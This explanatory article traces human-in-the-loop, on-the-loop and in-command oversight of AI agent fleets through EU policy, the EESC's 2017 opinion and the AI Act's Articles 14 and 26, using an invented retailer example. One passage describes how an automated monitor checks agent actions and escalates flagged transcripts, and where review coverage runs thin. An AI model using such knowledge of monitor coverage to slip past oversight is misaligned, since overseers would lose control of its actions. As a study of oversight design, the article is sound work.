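# Human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command oversight of fleets of AI agents

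## Three tiers of human oversight, and what a fleet of agents is

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that at least one person supervises an AI system and has the authority to change its actions or their outcomes (roughly the definition in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026)). European policy distinguishes three tiers. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. With a human in command, people oversee the system's overall activity and decide whether, when and how to use it. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) listed all three under the first of its seven requirements for a trustworthy system. In 2019 a typical AI system was a single model that scored a loan application or read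 a scan. By 2026 one person may be responsible for dozens of software agents working at once, and it is much less clear what each tier would require of that person.

In an invented example, a retailer runs 50 back-office agents under one supervisor. The agents settle refund claims, reorder stock and correct customer accounts. Each agent proposes 12 consequential actions an hour, meaning actions that change something outside its own workspace, such as paying out money, sending an email or deleting a record. Together, the agents propose 600 of these actions an hour. Properly reviewing one action (opening the customer's file, checking the amount, reading the draft email) takes one minute, so every hour of the fleet's work requires ten hours of review.

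### How an agent turns a goal into actions

*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) describes agentic capabilities as the ability to plan, use tools and work autonomously toward goals over long periods. A typical agent is a language model inside an ordinary program that gives it tools.

Suppose the supervisor gives one agent the goal of settling last week's complaints about late deliveries. The program gives the model this goal and a list of tools for looking up orders, issuing refunds and sending emails. The model writes a plan, then a single tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the details to fill in (refund, order 5512, 84 euros). The program carries out the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model writes another call based on that result, and the cycle repeats until the model reports that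 it has finished or the program reaches a limit on time or cost.

To move money from the bank account, the model writes a request and the program executes it, so the program can hold the request until a person clicks "approve". A human in the loop usually acts at that point, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists seven things a person might do: set the goal, approve the plan, confirm a transaction, monitor a stream of activity, intervene during execution, inspect the finished work, or investigate an incident. Each role comes with different information and a different workload. A supervisor who approves the plan "refund everyone whose parcel came late" cannot see that the agent will later type 840 euros instead of 84. One who confirms an 84-euro refund sees the correct amount but may miss that another agent refunded the same customer an hour ago.

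Developers build agents that ask their users for approval as they work, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore seems to go too far in calling approval of each action "impossible by construction" once an agent plans, acts and remembers across a long task. The obstacle to approving each action is the number of agents. One agent from the retailer's fleet would take up 12 minutes of the supervisor's hour, so five would take all of it and 50 would need ten supervisors.

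Some users also move from approving each action to watching the agent work, even where they could keep approving. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* gives usage data for Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Experienced users are more likely than new users to let the agent act without asking, but they also interrupt it more often. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. These figures come from one vendor and cover one product. Programmers can also undo many of an agent's mistakes, so the habit may not carry over to refunds.

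### The expert group's definitions

The European Commission set up the 52-member expert group in June 2018. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) describes following the group's guidelines as voluntary. Smuha had coordinated the group at the Commission but wrote the article in her own name. The definitions are therefore not law, though they have influenced how people discuss the law. The third tier also has its own political history.

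The group defines human-in-the-loop as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system, and adds that in many cases this is "neither possible nor desirable". For an agent, a decision cycle is one turn from tool call to result, so human-in-the-loop usually means that a person must approve each consequential action before the agent takes it. The retailer's supervisor can properly review 60 of the 600 actions that arrive each hour. If the agents wait for approval, the fleet slows to a tenth of its pace and each agent completes about one action an hour. The retailer could hire nine more reviewers, but that might cost more than the fleet saves. Or the supervisor could spend six seconds on each action, which is too short for a proper review.

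The group asks for a *capability* to intervene but does not say that anyone must use it, so a supervisor who could stop any of the 600 actions but looks at only 60 might satisfy the definition as written. That is probably not what most people understand when a company promises a human in the loop.

The group defines human-on-the-loop as the capability to intervene during the system's design cycle and to monitor its operation. For the fleet, this work starts before launch, when the retailer's engineers cap refunds at 200 euros, withhold the tool that deletes accounts, and test the agents on old complaints. After launch, the agents act immediately, while the supervisor watches a screen of alerts and pauses any agent that goes wrong. The drawback is the delay before the supervisor notices a fault. Each agent acts every five minutes, so a fault that goes unnoticed for ten minutes leads to two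 bad actions if one agent has it and 100 if all 50 share it, which is quite possible when they run on the same model. Monitoring also needs a signal that separates a bad action from a merely unusual one, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out.

Human-in-command has the widest definition. It covers the ability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its broader economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use the system in any particular situation. The group's examples include deciding not to use the system at all, setting how much discretion people keep while it runs, and making sure that someone can override its decisions. At the retailer, these decisions probably belong to a manager above the supervisor. She might keep the agents away from complaints about injuries, suspend them over Christmas when unusual orders pile up,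 or close the fleet after a quarter in which too many customers had to appeal. She can do all this without reading any tool calls, but she will learn late, if at all, that a particular refund was wrongly refused.

The group follows its definitions with a rule that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more extensive the testing and the stricter the governance it needs. The retailer may therefore give up the gate, but it must then run more trials before launch, set tighter limits and audit more closely. Nobody can work out from the guidelines how many test runs make up for 540 unread actions an hour. Still, the rule treats control over the system as a possible substitute for control over its individual acts, which is also the idea behind later proposals to move legal duties from actions to systems.

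### Where the loop words came from

The term "loop" comes from control engineering. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. A person is in such a loop when the cycle can't continue without them, as when a pilot flies by hand. In the 1970s, engineers studying remotely operated machines described supervisory control, in which a computer runs the loop while a person sets its goals and watches. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were working on undersea vehicles at MIT, published a ten-step scale of automation in 1978. At one step the computer acts only if the person approves, and at the next it acts unless the person stops it in time. These steps correspond roughly to human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight, terms that people first applied to AI policy decades later.

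Military planners adopted the vocabulary. A 2009 US Air Force plan expected people to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The argument over autonomous weapons made the terms widely known. A Human Rights Watch report of November 2012 sorted robotic weapons into three classes. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and uses force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon does both by itself, but an operator can override it. An out-of-the-loop weapon does both without human input. The US Defense Department issued its own policy the same month and called the on-the-loop arrangement "human-supervised".

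In the military sense, "on the loop" means live override, where a person can stop a weapon that is about to fire. The European group's broader definition also counts intervention at the design stage, and its passage on the second tier mentions "monitoring" the running system without spelling out a power to stop it. Override appears by name only among the examples of human-in-command. Nearly everyone reasonably reads the second tier as including some power to intervene, but the difference in wording matters for a fleet of agents. A retailer that tested its agents carefully and then left a screen for somebody to glance at could claim the European label with some plausibility, but would plainly fail the military definition.

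"Human in the loop" has since gained other meanings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* traces three that now meet in the user of an agent: a person who must prevent unintended harm (from aviation), one who authorises consequential actions (from autonomous weapons), and one whose responses supply material for further training (from machine learning). The retailer's supervisor may be doing all three by clicking "approve". *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies the term to systems in which agents take most routine decisions and people handle exceptions and high-risk cases, which is close to what the expert group would call on the loop. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the loop to requirements, design, deployment and governance, which together cover nearly everything an organisation does with a system.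 Readers therefore learn very little from a claim that a fleet has "a human in the loop" unless it specifies what the human sees and can stop.

### Object as well as strength

People in industry tend to treat the tiers as points on a single scale. Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that human-in-the-loop is the current default, and many expected to move to human-on-the-loop as confidence grew. One, speaking of the energy industry, wanted people always in the loop at first and then gradually less involved. An interviewee from defence surveillance was the exception, because national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, which rules out the move however good the technology becomes.

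A person who approves every refund does control refunds more tightly than a person who watches a screen, as the dial shows, but the two roles also differ in kind. In Baum and Laux's taxonomy, which *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* adopts, a human in the loop is *constitutive*, because the process produces no output without them. A human on the loop is *corrective*, because they stand outside a process that would run anyway and can change or stop what it produces. Baum and Laux conclude that oversight proper is a form of being on the loop, and that a person who routinely passes every output through a gate supplies no oversight at all. The expert group, by contrast, counts the gate as one way to achieve oversight. Baum and Laux's conclusion is fair for six-second approvals, but it seems a little too strict for gates in general, because a supervisor who really reads the proposal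 and sometimes refuses it is correcting the agent, even if the diagram places her in the loop.

Oversight can also be divided by when it happens. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) discusses a scheme with design decisions before a system runs, operational decisions while it runs and review afterwards. It objects that timing alone doesn't show whether control sits with governance, with the people and procedures around the machine, or with the engineering. The expert group's tiers support this objection, because human-on-the-loop oversight covers both design and operation, and a decision to stop using the fleet can come in any of the three periods.

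The clearest difference between the tiers is what the human controls. A person in the loop controls a single action, such as a refund to one customer. A person on the loop controls an operation, such as 50 agents doing a day's work. A person in command controls how agents are used, such as whether a retailer should let software settle complaints, and which ones. Doing well at one tier doesn't make up for neglecting another. A supervisor could judge every refund correctly in a fleet that should never have handled injury claims, and a manager could choose the right uses for agents that nobody watches.

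Because each tier oversees something different, one fleet can have all three. Suppose the retailer requires approval for refunds above 200 euros (and lifts the engineers' cap to allow them), and that these make up 30 of the 600 hourly actions. The supervisor spends half of each hour on approvals and the other half on alerts from the remaining 570 actions, while the manager reviews complaints and error rates monthly and decides whether to continue. Choosing a tier for one action therefore doesn't determine the tier for the whole fleet. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends this kind of layering, though it calls the top layer "over the loop" and gives it a narrower job, setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance. A separate literature covers which actions should need approval.

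### How large fleets are in 2026

Fifty agents is a modest number by AI companies' standards. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, puts it at over 30,000). Many employees share the platform, and neither report gives the number of people supervising the agents, so we can't calculate a ratio of agents to supervisors.

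Anthropic describes a system in which an automated monitor, rather than a person, checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. A second automated system reads transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, which passes about 50 of the most serious to people. The employees who set the agents to work presumably check results too. Reviewing all billion decisions by hand, at a minute each, would have taken about 100,000 people working full time for the month, though many of the decisions must have been trivial.

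Some fleets are small. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 demonstration in which nine agents worked in parallel on one AI safety research problem. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings through a common forum, for 800 hours in total. If nine agents proposed consequential actions at the retailer's rate, they would produce 108 an hour, nearly twice what one careful reviewer can read.

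People disagree about what the law should require when a fleet produces more actions than its supervisor can review. Some think a person must keep approving actions, or at least the most serious ones, because approval is the last chance to stop a particular harm. Others think the law should focus on how organisations design, limit, test and run the whole system, because approval doesn't protect anyone if the supervisor has no time to consider each action.

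## How "human in command" entered European policy

The expert group's third tier came from an argument about work. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU's lawmakers on behalf of employers, workers and other organised groups, recommended a "human-in-command" approach to AI on 31 May 2017, nearly two years before the expert group published its guidelines. Charles Billings, a NASA researcher, had already written in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991) that the human operator, meaning the pilot, must be in command. The Committee did not cite him, and it was addressing the much broader question of who decides which work machines should do.

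The EESC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017) is an own-initiative opinion, meaning the Committee chose the subject and no institution had to act on its advice. The rapporteur, the member who drafts an opinion and defends it in debate, was Catelijne Muller, a Dutch former lawyer from the Workers' Group. According to the Polish edition in the Official Journal, the EESC's *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017), 159 members voted for it and 3 against, with 14 abstentions. Employers hold about a third of the seats, so many employer members probably voted for it.

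### What the Committee asked for

The opinion covers 11 areas, from privacy to warfare, and uses "human-in-command" in more than one sense. In its recommendations, the Committee wanted AI to develop responsibly, safely and usefully, with machines remaining machines and people controlling them at all times. It repeated this just after a passage on superintelligence and kill switches, where it reads like a demand about safety engineering. In the passages on work, the Committee wanted employees to help develop the systems they would work with, so that they kept enough autonomy, control and pleasure in the job. It added, without using the phrase, that governments and the social partners (employers' organisations and trade unions) can determine how AI enters the workplace and should make full use of that ability.

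In the press release for the EESC opinion *Artificial Intelligence*, Muller said that people should be "in command of if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives". Her examples were whether we want AI to perform certain jobs, provide care or take medical decisions. The Committee's press office said that she meant more than technical control, and that the Committee did not want to leave these questions to business.

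For the retailer with 50 agents, technical control means the refund cap, the alerts and the button that pauses an agent. All of these could work perfectly while nobody outside the company had any say in whether software should settle customers' complaints. Command in Muller's sense covers that earlier decision. The Committee named the parties who should decide together, but did not specify who prevails when they disagree.

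### "Machines remain machines"

The insistence that machines remain machines was also directed against the European Parliament's request, in February 2017, that the Commission consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, so that the robots themselves could owe compensation for damage. On the day of the Committee's vote, Robohub expected this question to cause the most disagreement (*Livestream*, 2017).

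The Committee opposed any legal personality for robots or AI. It argued that liability law both compensates victims and gives producers a reason to prevent harm, and that producers could lose that reason if the robot bore the risk instead. Suppose one of the retailer's agents wrongly cancels an order and costs a small supplier 20,000 euros. If only the agent is liable and its compensation fund holds 1,000 euros, the supplier loses the other 19,000, and the retailer has little financial reason to test the next agent more carefully. A law could weaken this objection by requiring a larger fund or compulsory insurance, but someone would still have to set the right amount in advance.

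The Committee also rejected the comparison with limited companies, arguing that a natural person is always ultimately responsible for a company. This seems the weaker part of its case, because limited liability exists to protect shareholders from having to pay a company's debts themselves. But the broader position is coherent. If a machine can't be responsible, some person or firm has to be, and whoever is responsible for a machine should have the power to decide about it.

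### From the Committee to the expert group

The Commission announced its expert group on 9 March 2018. According to EU Reporter's *#EESC backs Commissioner Ansip's outline of forthcoming #ArtificialIntelligence strategy*, Muller said the announcement had fully taken up the Committee's requests for an ethical code, a European AI infrastructure, a review of existing law and more innovation. That list did not include human-in-command. Three months later she claimed that the Commission had adopted her suggestions almost completely, as Solal reported in *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence* (2018). Muller was judging the success of her own campaign, but she did get a seat on the expert group.

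By then Muller herself was using the phrase more narrowly. She told reporters that humans should take high-risk decisions, perhaps with a machine's help. A machine could take other decisions as long as a human could explain its reasons, which required a human "in command". Under that definition, the retailer could comply by employing someone who can explain why an agent refused a refund, without having to ask anyone whether agents should be refusing refunds.

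The EESC's *Artificial intelligence*, an opinion on jobs, recommended applying and strengthening existing commitments to inform and consult workers when employers introduce AI. The Committee also wanted the coming ethics guidelines to prevent people from becoming subordinate to machines, according to Agence Europe's *EESC calls for safeguards on AI and interaction between human beings* (2018). In a January 2019 position paper, it asked for the guidelines to include transparency about AI that employers use to hire staff or assess their performance.

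### What changed between the draft and the final guidelines

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018. The draft lists Muller among the group's 52 members, along with one from the European Trade Union Confederation and others from companies such as Google, IBM, Airbus and Bosch. It does not mention any of the three tiers by name. The group placed human oversight fourth in an alphabetical list of ten requirements, under the heading "Governance of AI Autonomy". It wanted more or earlier human intervention where a system has a greater effect on society, and it wanted users, particularly at work, to be free not to follow a system's recommendations. Its questions for developers included whether there was a "stop button" and who in the organisation was responsible for keeping systems under human responsibility.

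The draft's most political statement is in a footnote about personal autonomy, where the group said that people should have a right to decide, individually and collectively, how AI works in their workplace. This is close to what the Committee wanted in 2017 and arguably stronger, since a right to decide goes further than a right to take part in discussions.

The final guidelines came out in April 2019, after a public consultation. The group cut the ten requirements to seven and put "human agency and oversight" first. It also added names and definitions for the three tiers, and a requirement that public enforcers be able to exercise oversight in line with their mandates. The group published the text under its collective name, so it doesn't show who proposed the third tier, though Muller is the most likely candidate.

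In the final text, the group kept the "when and how" of Muller's 2017 formula, "if, when and how", in its definition of the third tier, moved the "if" to its examples, and dropped her phrase "our daily lives". The definition doesn't specify who should be able to decide, and because the group was mainly advising those who build and use AI systems, most readers will assume that it means the organisation using the system. The group also introduced command as one of several governance mechanisms through which an organisation *may* achieve oversight, whereas in 2017 it had been the approach that Europe as a whole should take.

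The final text is also milder than the draft on workers' collective role. The group recommends informing and consulting workers, and letting them participate, while an organisation introduces AI, but it puts this advice under the requirement on diversity and fairness, not the one on oversight. Even after thorough consultation, an employer can do exactly what it had planned, which a collective right to decide would prevent.

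Another change makes the final text more useful for fleets. In the draft, the group wanted more testing and stricter governance for systems with more autonomy. In the final version, it wanted them for systems over which a human can exercise less oversight. If the retailer grows from five agents to 50 under the same supervisor, no single agent becomes more autonomous, so the draft rule arguably requires nothing new. But the supervisor can give each agent only a tenth as much attention, so the final rule requires more testing and stricter governance.

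In July 2020 the group turned its guidelines into a voluntary questionnaire, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Organisations state whether a human-in-the-loop, a human-on-the-loop or a human-in-command oversees their system, and may choose more than one. They also state whether these people have had training and whether someone can safely abort an operation. The question about informing and consulting affected workers and their representatives is in a separate section, on society and the environment. The retailer could therefore select "human-in-command" and also report that it had consulted nobody, which the Committee in 2017 would have seen as close to a contradiction.

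### The ILO and the social partners

Two labour bodies took up the idea and defined it somewhat differently. In *Work for a Brighter Future* (January 2019), the International Labour Organization's Global Commission on the Future of Work endorsed a human-in-command approach, which it said ensures that human beings take the final decisions affecting work. In the same recommendation, it called on workers and managers to negotiate the design of work.

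Under this definition, command applies to particular decisions, such as dismissing a worker or allocating a shift, so it resembles human-in-the-loop oversight. The retailer's refunds would mostly fall outside it. If an agent also drew up the warehouse rota or rated the supervisor's performance, a person would have to make the final decision each time. This definition is narrower than Muller's, but the duty is more exact, and an inspector could probably check compliance more easily.

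In June 2020 the European social partners, including the European Trade Union Confederation and the employers' federation BusinessEurope, signed a *Framework Agreement on Digitalisation*. They wrote "human in control" where the Committee had written "human in command", and agreed that workplaces should guarantee human control over machines and AI. Where employers use AI in recruitment, appraisal, promotion or dismissal, workers should receive information about it, and those affected can request human intervention or contest the decision. The signatories also committed to a joint process in which employers and workers' representatives assess a new technology, agree on measures and review them. This process is perhaps the closest the 2017 idea came to a procedure. The agreement doesn't give workers' representatives a veto, and the signatories left their national members to implement it according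 to local practice.

### One phrase for opposite demands

The Committee continued to issue opinions as the Commission moved towards legislation. The EESC's *Human-centric artificial intelligence* (2019), adopted in October by 198 votes to 1 with 4 abstentions, responded to the Commission's communication on the expert group's seven requirements. The Committee supported human oversight and added that people must remain free to decide differently from the AI system. It wanted employers to consult workers beforehand and workers to have the training to stop machines in an emergency. It also doubted that oversight would be enough to establish who is responsible, and asked for clear rules assigning responsibility to people or legal entities. The dispute over electronic persons had raised a similar concern, and it applies to agents too, because having a supervisor in the process doesn't settle whether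 she, the retailer or the agents' developer should pay for a mistake.

Muller was again rapporteur for the Committee's September 2021 opinion on the proposed AI Act. In it, the Committee cited its human-in-command approach as a reason to reserve certain decisions for humans by law, in fields such as the courts, social services, healthcare and labour relations. Such a rule would bind every organisation in the field, so no company could treat it as one of three oversight options.

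By 2025, EESC members on both sides of an argument about new AI legislation were relying on the phrase "human in command". In *Pro-worker AI*, for which Franca Salis-Madinier was rapporteur, the Committee insisted that humans remain in control in all interactions with machines. It asked for an EU legal instrument to enforce social dialogue on deploying AI, including stronger information and consultation rules when an employer introduces high-risk systems. Twenty-two members from the employers' side proposed replacing the whole opinion. In *Pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Ardhe, Blijlevens and colleagues (2025) agreed that AI must always follow the human-in-command principle. They argued that EU law on AI already follows it, that further legislation would discourage investment, and that the Commission should let companies develop responsible approaches within the current rules.

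The employers described social dialogue as essential and wanted more resources for it, but they objected to a new law that would compel workers' involvement. The Committee rejected their text by 136 votes to 112, with 11 abstentions. Stefano Mallia, the president of the Employers' Group, said that enforcing the existing framework would ensure that people follow the principle, according to BIA's *EESC Employers' Group lodges counter-opinion*. Almost everyone in the Committee could vote for human-in-command in 2017 and still could eight years later, which suggests that the phrase alone commits its users to very little.

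### Who would command the retailer's fleet

Suppose the retailer starts with five agents and wants to expand to 50. On the managerial reading, which comes from the final guidelines and the assessment list, the supervisor's manager is in command. She needs figures on the whole fleet and some idea of when she would stop it. The retailer would decide which figures she gets (appeals, reversed refunds, complaints from suppliers), how often she gets them, and who can act when she is away. She can add the 45 agents without anyone else's consent.

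On the political reading, which comes from the 2017 opinion, several parties share command and exercise it earlier. Legislators would settle which decisions no retailer may hand to software. The retailer would then negotiate the rest with its workers' representatives: whether agents should settle complaints at all, what happens to the staff who used to settle them, how many agents one supervisor may have, and whether she can overrule an agent without hurting her performance figures. They might agree on 20 agents for six months, leave injury complaints to people, and require a new agreement before any expansion to 50. Muller's "we" presumably includes customers too, although the Committee proposed no way for them to take part.

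The managerial reading works better when something goes wrong quickly. If all 50 agents start paying refunds twice, somebody needs the authority to stop them within minutes, and a negotiated agreement helps only if it names that person. The political reading works better for harms that don't appear in the manager's figures. Those figures may all look good even when the fleet is wearing out its supervisor or wrongly refusing customers who are unlikely to appeal.

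Sharing command also requires a rule for deadlock, and without one the employer usually decides. Germany has such a rule for technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement before introducing it, and a conciliation board decides if the two sides cannot agree. A log of every approval the supervisor clicks would probably count as such technology. A German works council could therefore delay the retailer's fleet over the log, even though the same provision gives it no veto over the use of software to settle the complaints.

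## What EU law asks of the people who oversee AI systems

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and border control. Article 14 sets out this requirement without naming the three tiers. Its duties fall on the provider, the party that develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name. Article 26 adds duties for the deployer, the party that uses the system under its authority. If the retailer buys its 50 agents from a software company, the software company is the provider and the retailer is the deployer.

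### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text as of 27 July 2026, marks no passage as amended by that summer's changes to the Act. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design a high-risk system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. A company that sold agents with no alerts and no way to pause them would probably breach this paragraph even if the agents never made a mistake. The words "while it is in use" also mean that a provider cannot rely on careful design and testing alone, which the expert group's wording arguably allowed.

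Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, during both normal use and foreseeable misuse. The paragraph gives particular weight to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The overseer is therefore expected to catch risks that testing and data checks have missed.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The expert group allowed more testing and stricter governance to make up for weaker oversight, but paragraph 3 seems to require more oversight when a system has more autonomy. Providers can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The software company might build a pause button and also instruct the retailer to check a sample of decisions every day. The company would then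 be planning the work of a supervisor it doesn't know. Maxine Setiawan of the consultancy Accenture raised this problem on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast, saying that recruiters and other end users are so far removed from the developers that they may not know how to spot an error.

Under paragraph 4, the overseer must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies, which is on-the-loop work. She must also be able to interpret its output correctly, which she needs to do whether she approves actions in advance or watches them happen.

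The overseer must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output, or to miss what it fails to flag, even when other evidence contradicts it. This requirement matters most for a person in the loop, who sees a recommendation and must decide whether to accept it. Such a person will find it easier to be aware of the bias than to resist it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier doubt that authorities can readily enforce a duty of awareness. They ask whether the law should regulate the risk of the bias itself, since the bias arises partly from a system's design and the setting in which people use it.

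The overseer must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Deciding not to use it resembles human-in-command oversight, though here the power belongs to the overseer, who may be quite junior. Overriding and reversing are on-the-loop powers, and "reverse" implies that some outputs will already have taken effect when the overseer reviews them.

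Finally, the overseer must be able to stop the system in a safe state. For agents, this is harder than cutting the power. If an agent stops after cancelling an order but before refunding it, the customer has neither the goods nor the money, so a safe stop means finishing or undoing the task. With this clause, the EU's legislators added the live override that the expert group had left unclear in its definition of the second tier.

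Only paragraph 5 requires anyone to approve each output, and it covers one use, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a station camera against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this two-person rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are probably the fields where such systems are most common.

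### What the deployer must add

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A supervisor who needs her manager's permission to pause an agent lacks the authority, even if she understands every alert. If she has the authority but receives 600 actions an hour, she arguably lacks the support, although the AI Act doesn't specify whether support includes enough time.

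The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when people use it as instructed, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. These duties make human-in-command oversight mandatory, whereas the expert group had offered it as an option.

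Employers must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. This is much less than the European Economic and Social Committee wanted in 2017, because an employer can start using the system within days of informing its staff, unless national law gives workers stronger rights.

### What counts as effective

The Act doesn't define "effectively", and scholars disagree about what counts as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats three standards as unsettled: what counts as effective oversight, what counts as recognising automation bias, and what counts as understanding a system's limitations well enough.

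Laux had already argued, in a 2023 article on "institutionalised distrust", that the legislators cared about the competence of overseers but gave little guidance on how to make oversight work. He wanted institutions that expect overseers to fail and guard against it. On the Oxford Internet Institute podcast, he distinguished two ways of judging compliance. One is to tick a box once a company has instructed its overseer, even if it only handed her two sheets of paper saying that bias and errors are bad. The other is to test afterwards whether she uses the instructions as the company intended. Laux would like researchers to test every such policy before anyone trusts it, though he accepts that this is slow and expensive for a business.

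In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues from computer science, philosophy, psychology and law regard oversight as effective when the overseer has enough power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, control over their own conduct, and intentions that fit the role. An inspector could assess most of these conditions without waiting for an error.

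The retailer's supervisor can meet one standard and fail another. She passes the checklist because she has been trained and has a stop button. Suppose an inspector plants 100 wrong actions among the 600 that arrive in an hour. If she reviews 60 at random, she will see about ten of the planted ones, so she fails Laux's test unless the alerts lead her to most of the others. Of the conditions set by Sterz and colleagues, she meets the one on power and probably the one on intentions, but she has poor access to the facts about the 540 actions she doesn't open.

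Courts have not yet had to choose between the testing approach and the checklist approach. Testing seems to fit paragraph 2 best, because a person who finds a tenth of the errors does little to minimise the risk. But providers can point to the wording of paragraphs 1 and 4, which requires them only to make oversight *possible*, and a checklist is much easier for an authority to enforce.

Laux also thinks that agents work too fast for anyone to monitor and interrupt them meaningfully without AI tools, a situation he compared to a hall of mirrors. Ali Shah of Accenture, on the same podcast, welcomed such tools and described an insurer that uses independent AI systems to show its human overseers where claims handling might be going wrong. Under Article 14, a provider can build monitoring software into a system as an oversight measure. However, paragraph 1 requires that "natural persons" can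 oversee the system effectively, so an automated monitor like Anthropic's could support the overseer of a high-risk fleet but not replace her.

### When a fleet is high-risk

All of these duties depend on whether a system is high-risk, and an AI system can qualify in two ways. It can be a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needs an independent safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. It can also have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement.

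The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, treat the second route's list of uses as exhaustive and make the system's intended purpose decisive. Putting a person in the loop therefore doesn't take a system off the list. In the draft's employment examples, a tool that ranks CVs is high-risk even when [recruiters keep the discretion to override it], because the ranking is still a main input to the decision. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

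Systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks and do not profile people are exempt. Human involvement can help show that a task is preparatory, but it is not enough on its own to make a system exempt. The Commission's examples of exempt systems include one that schedules interviews and one that sends applicants an acknowledgement.

Where several AI systems jointly influence a decision about a person, the European Commission assesses them as one system, and it expressly includes agents that coordinate through linked actions. A provider therefore can't avoid the rules by dividing the work among many agents. If one agent extracts facts from CVs and another uses them to score applicants, the first loses the exemption it would have had alone. A scheduling agent could keep its exemption if it is separable from the scoring.

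Many agents are general-purpose products, so their intended purpose is harder to determine. If a provider presents its agents as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertisements show the agents sifting CVs. If the provider clearly excludes recruitment and the retailer uses the agents for it anyway, the retailer has changed the purpose and takes on the provider's obligations, including the design duties in Article 14.

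The retailer's original back-office fleet is probably outside Annex III, so neither Article 14 nor Article 26 would apply to it, however many agents it has.

### The new dates

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to its preamble, late technical standards and late national arrangements made compliance a heavier burden than expected. The amendment postponed the start date for systems on the Annex III list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reports. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

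The Omnibus also softened a duty on providers and deployers of all AI systems, high-risk or not. They had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI, and now they must take measures to support that literacy. For the supervisor of the refund fleet, this may be the only rule in the Act about her preparation for the job.

Some fleets may remain outside the high-risk rules for longer. The rules apply to systems already on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. Providers often replace the model inside an agent, so whether the rules apply to an older system will largely depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

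### Two laws that protect single decisions

Article 14 does not give a person harmed by a single wrong output the right to have a human look at it, though other EU laws do give such rights. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at the Université Grenoble Alpes, suggested that organisations planning their oversight could take cues from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), according to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*.

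Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards.

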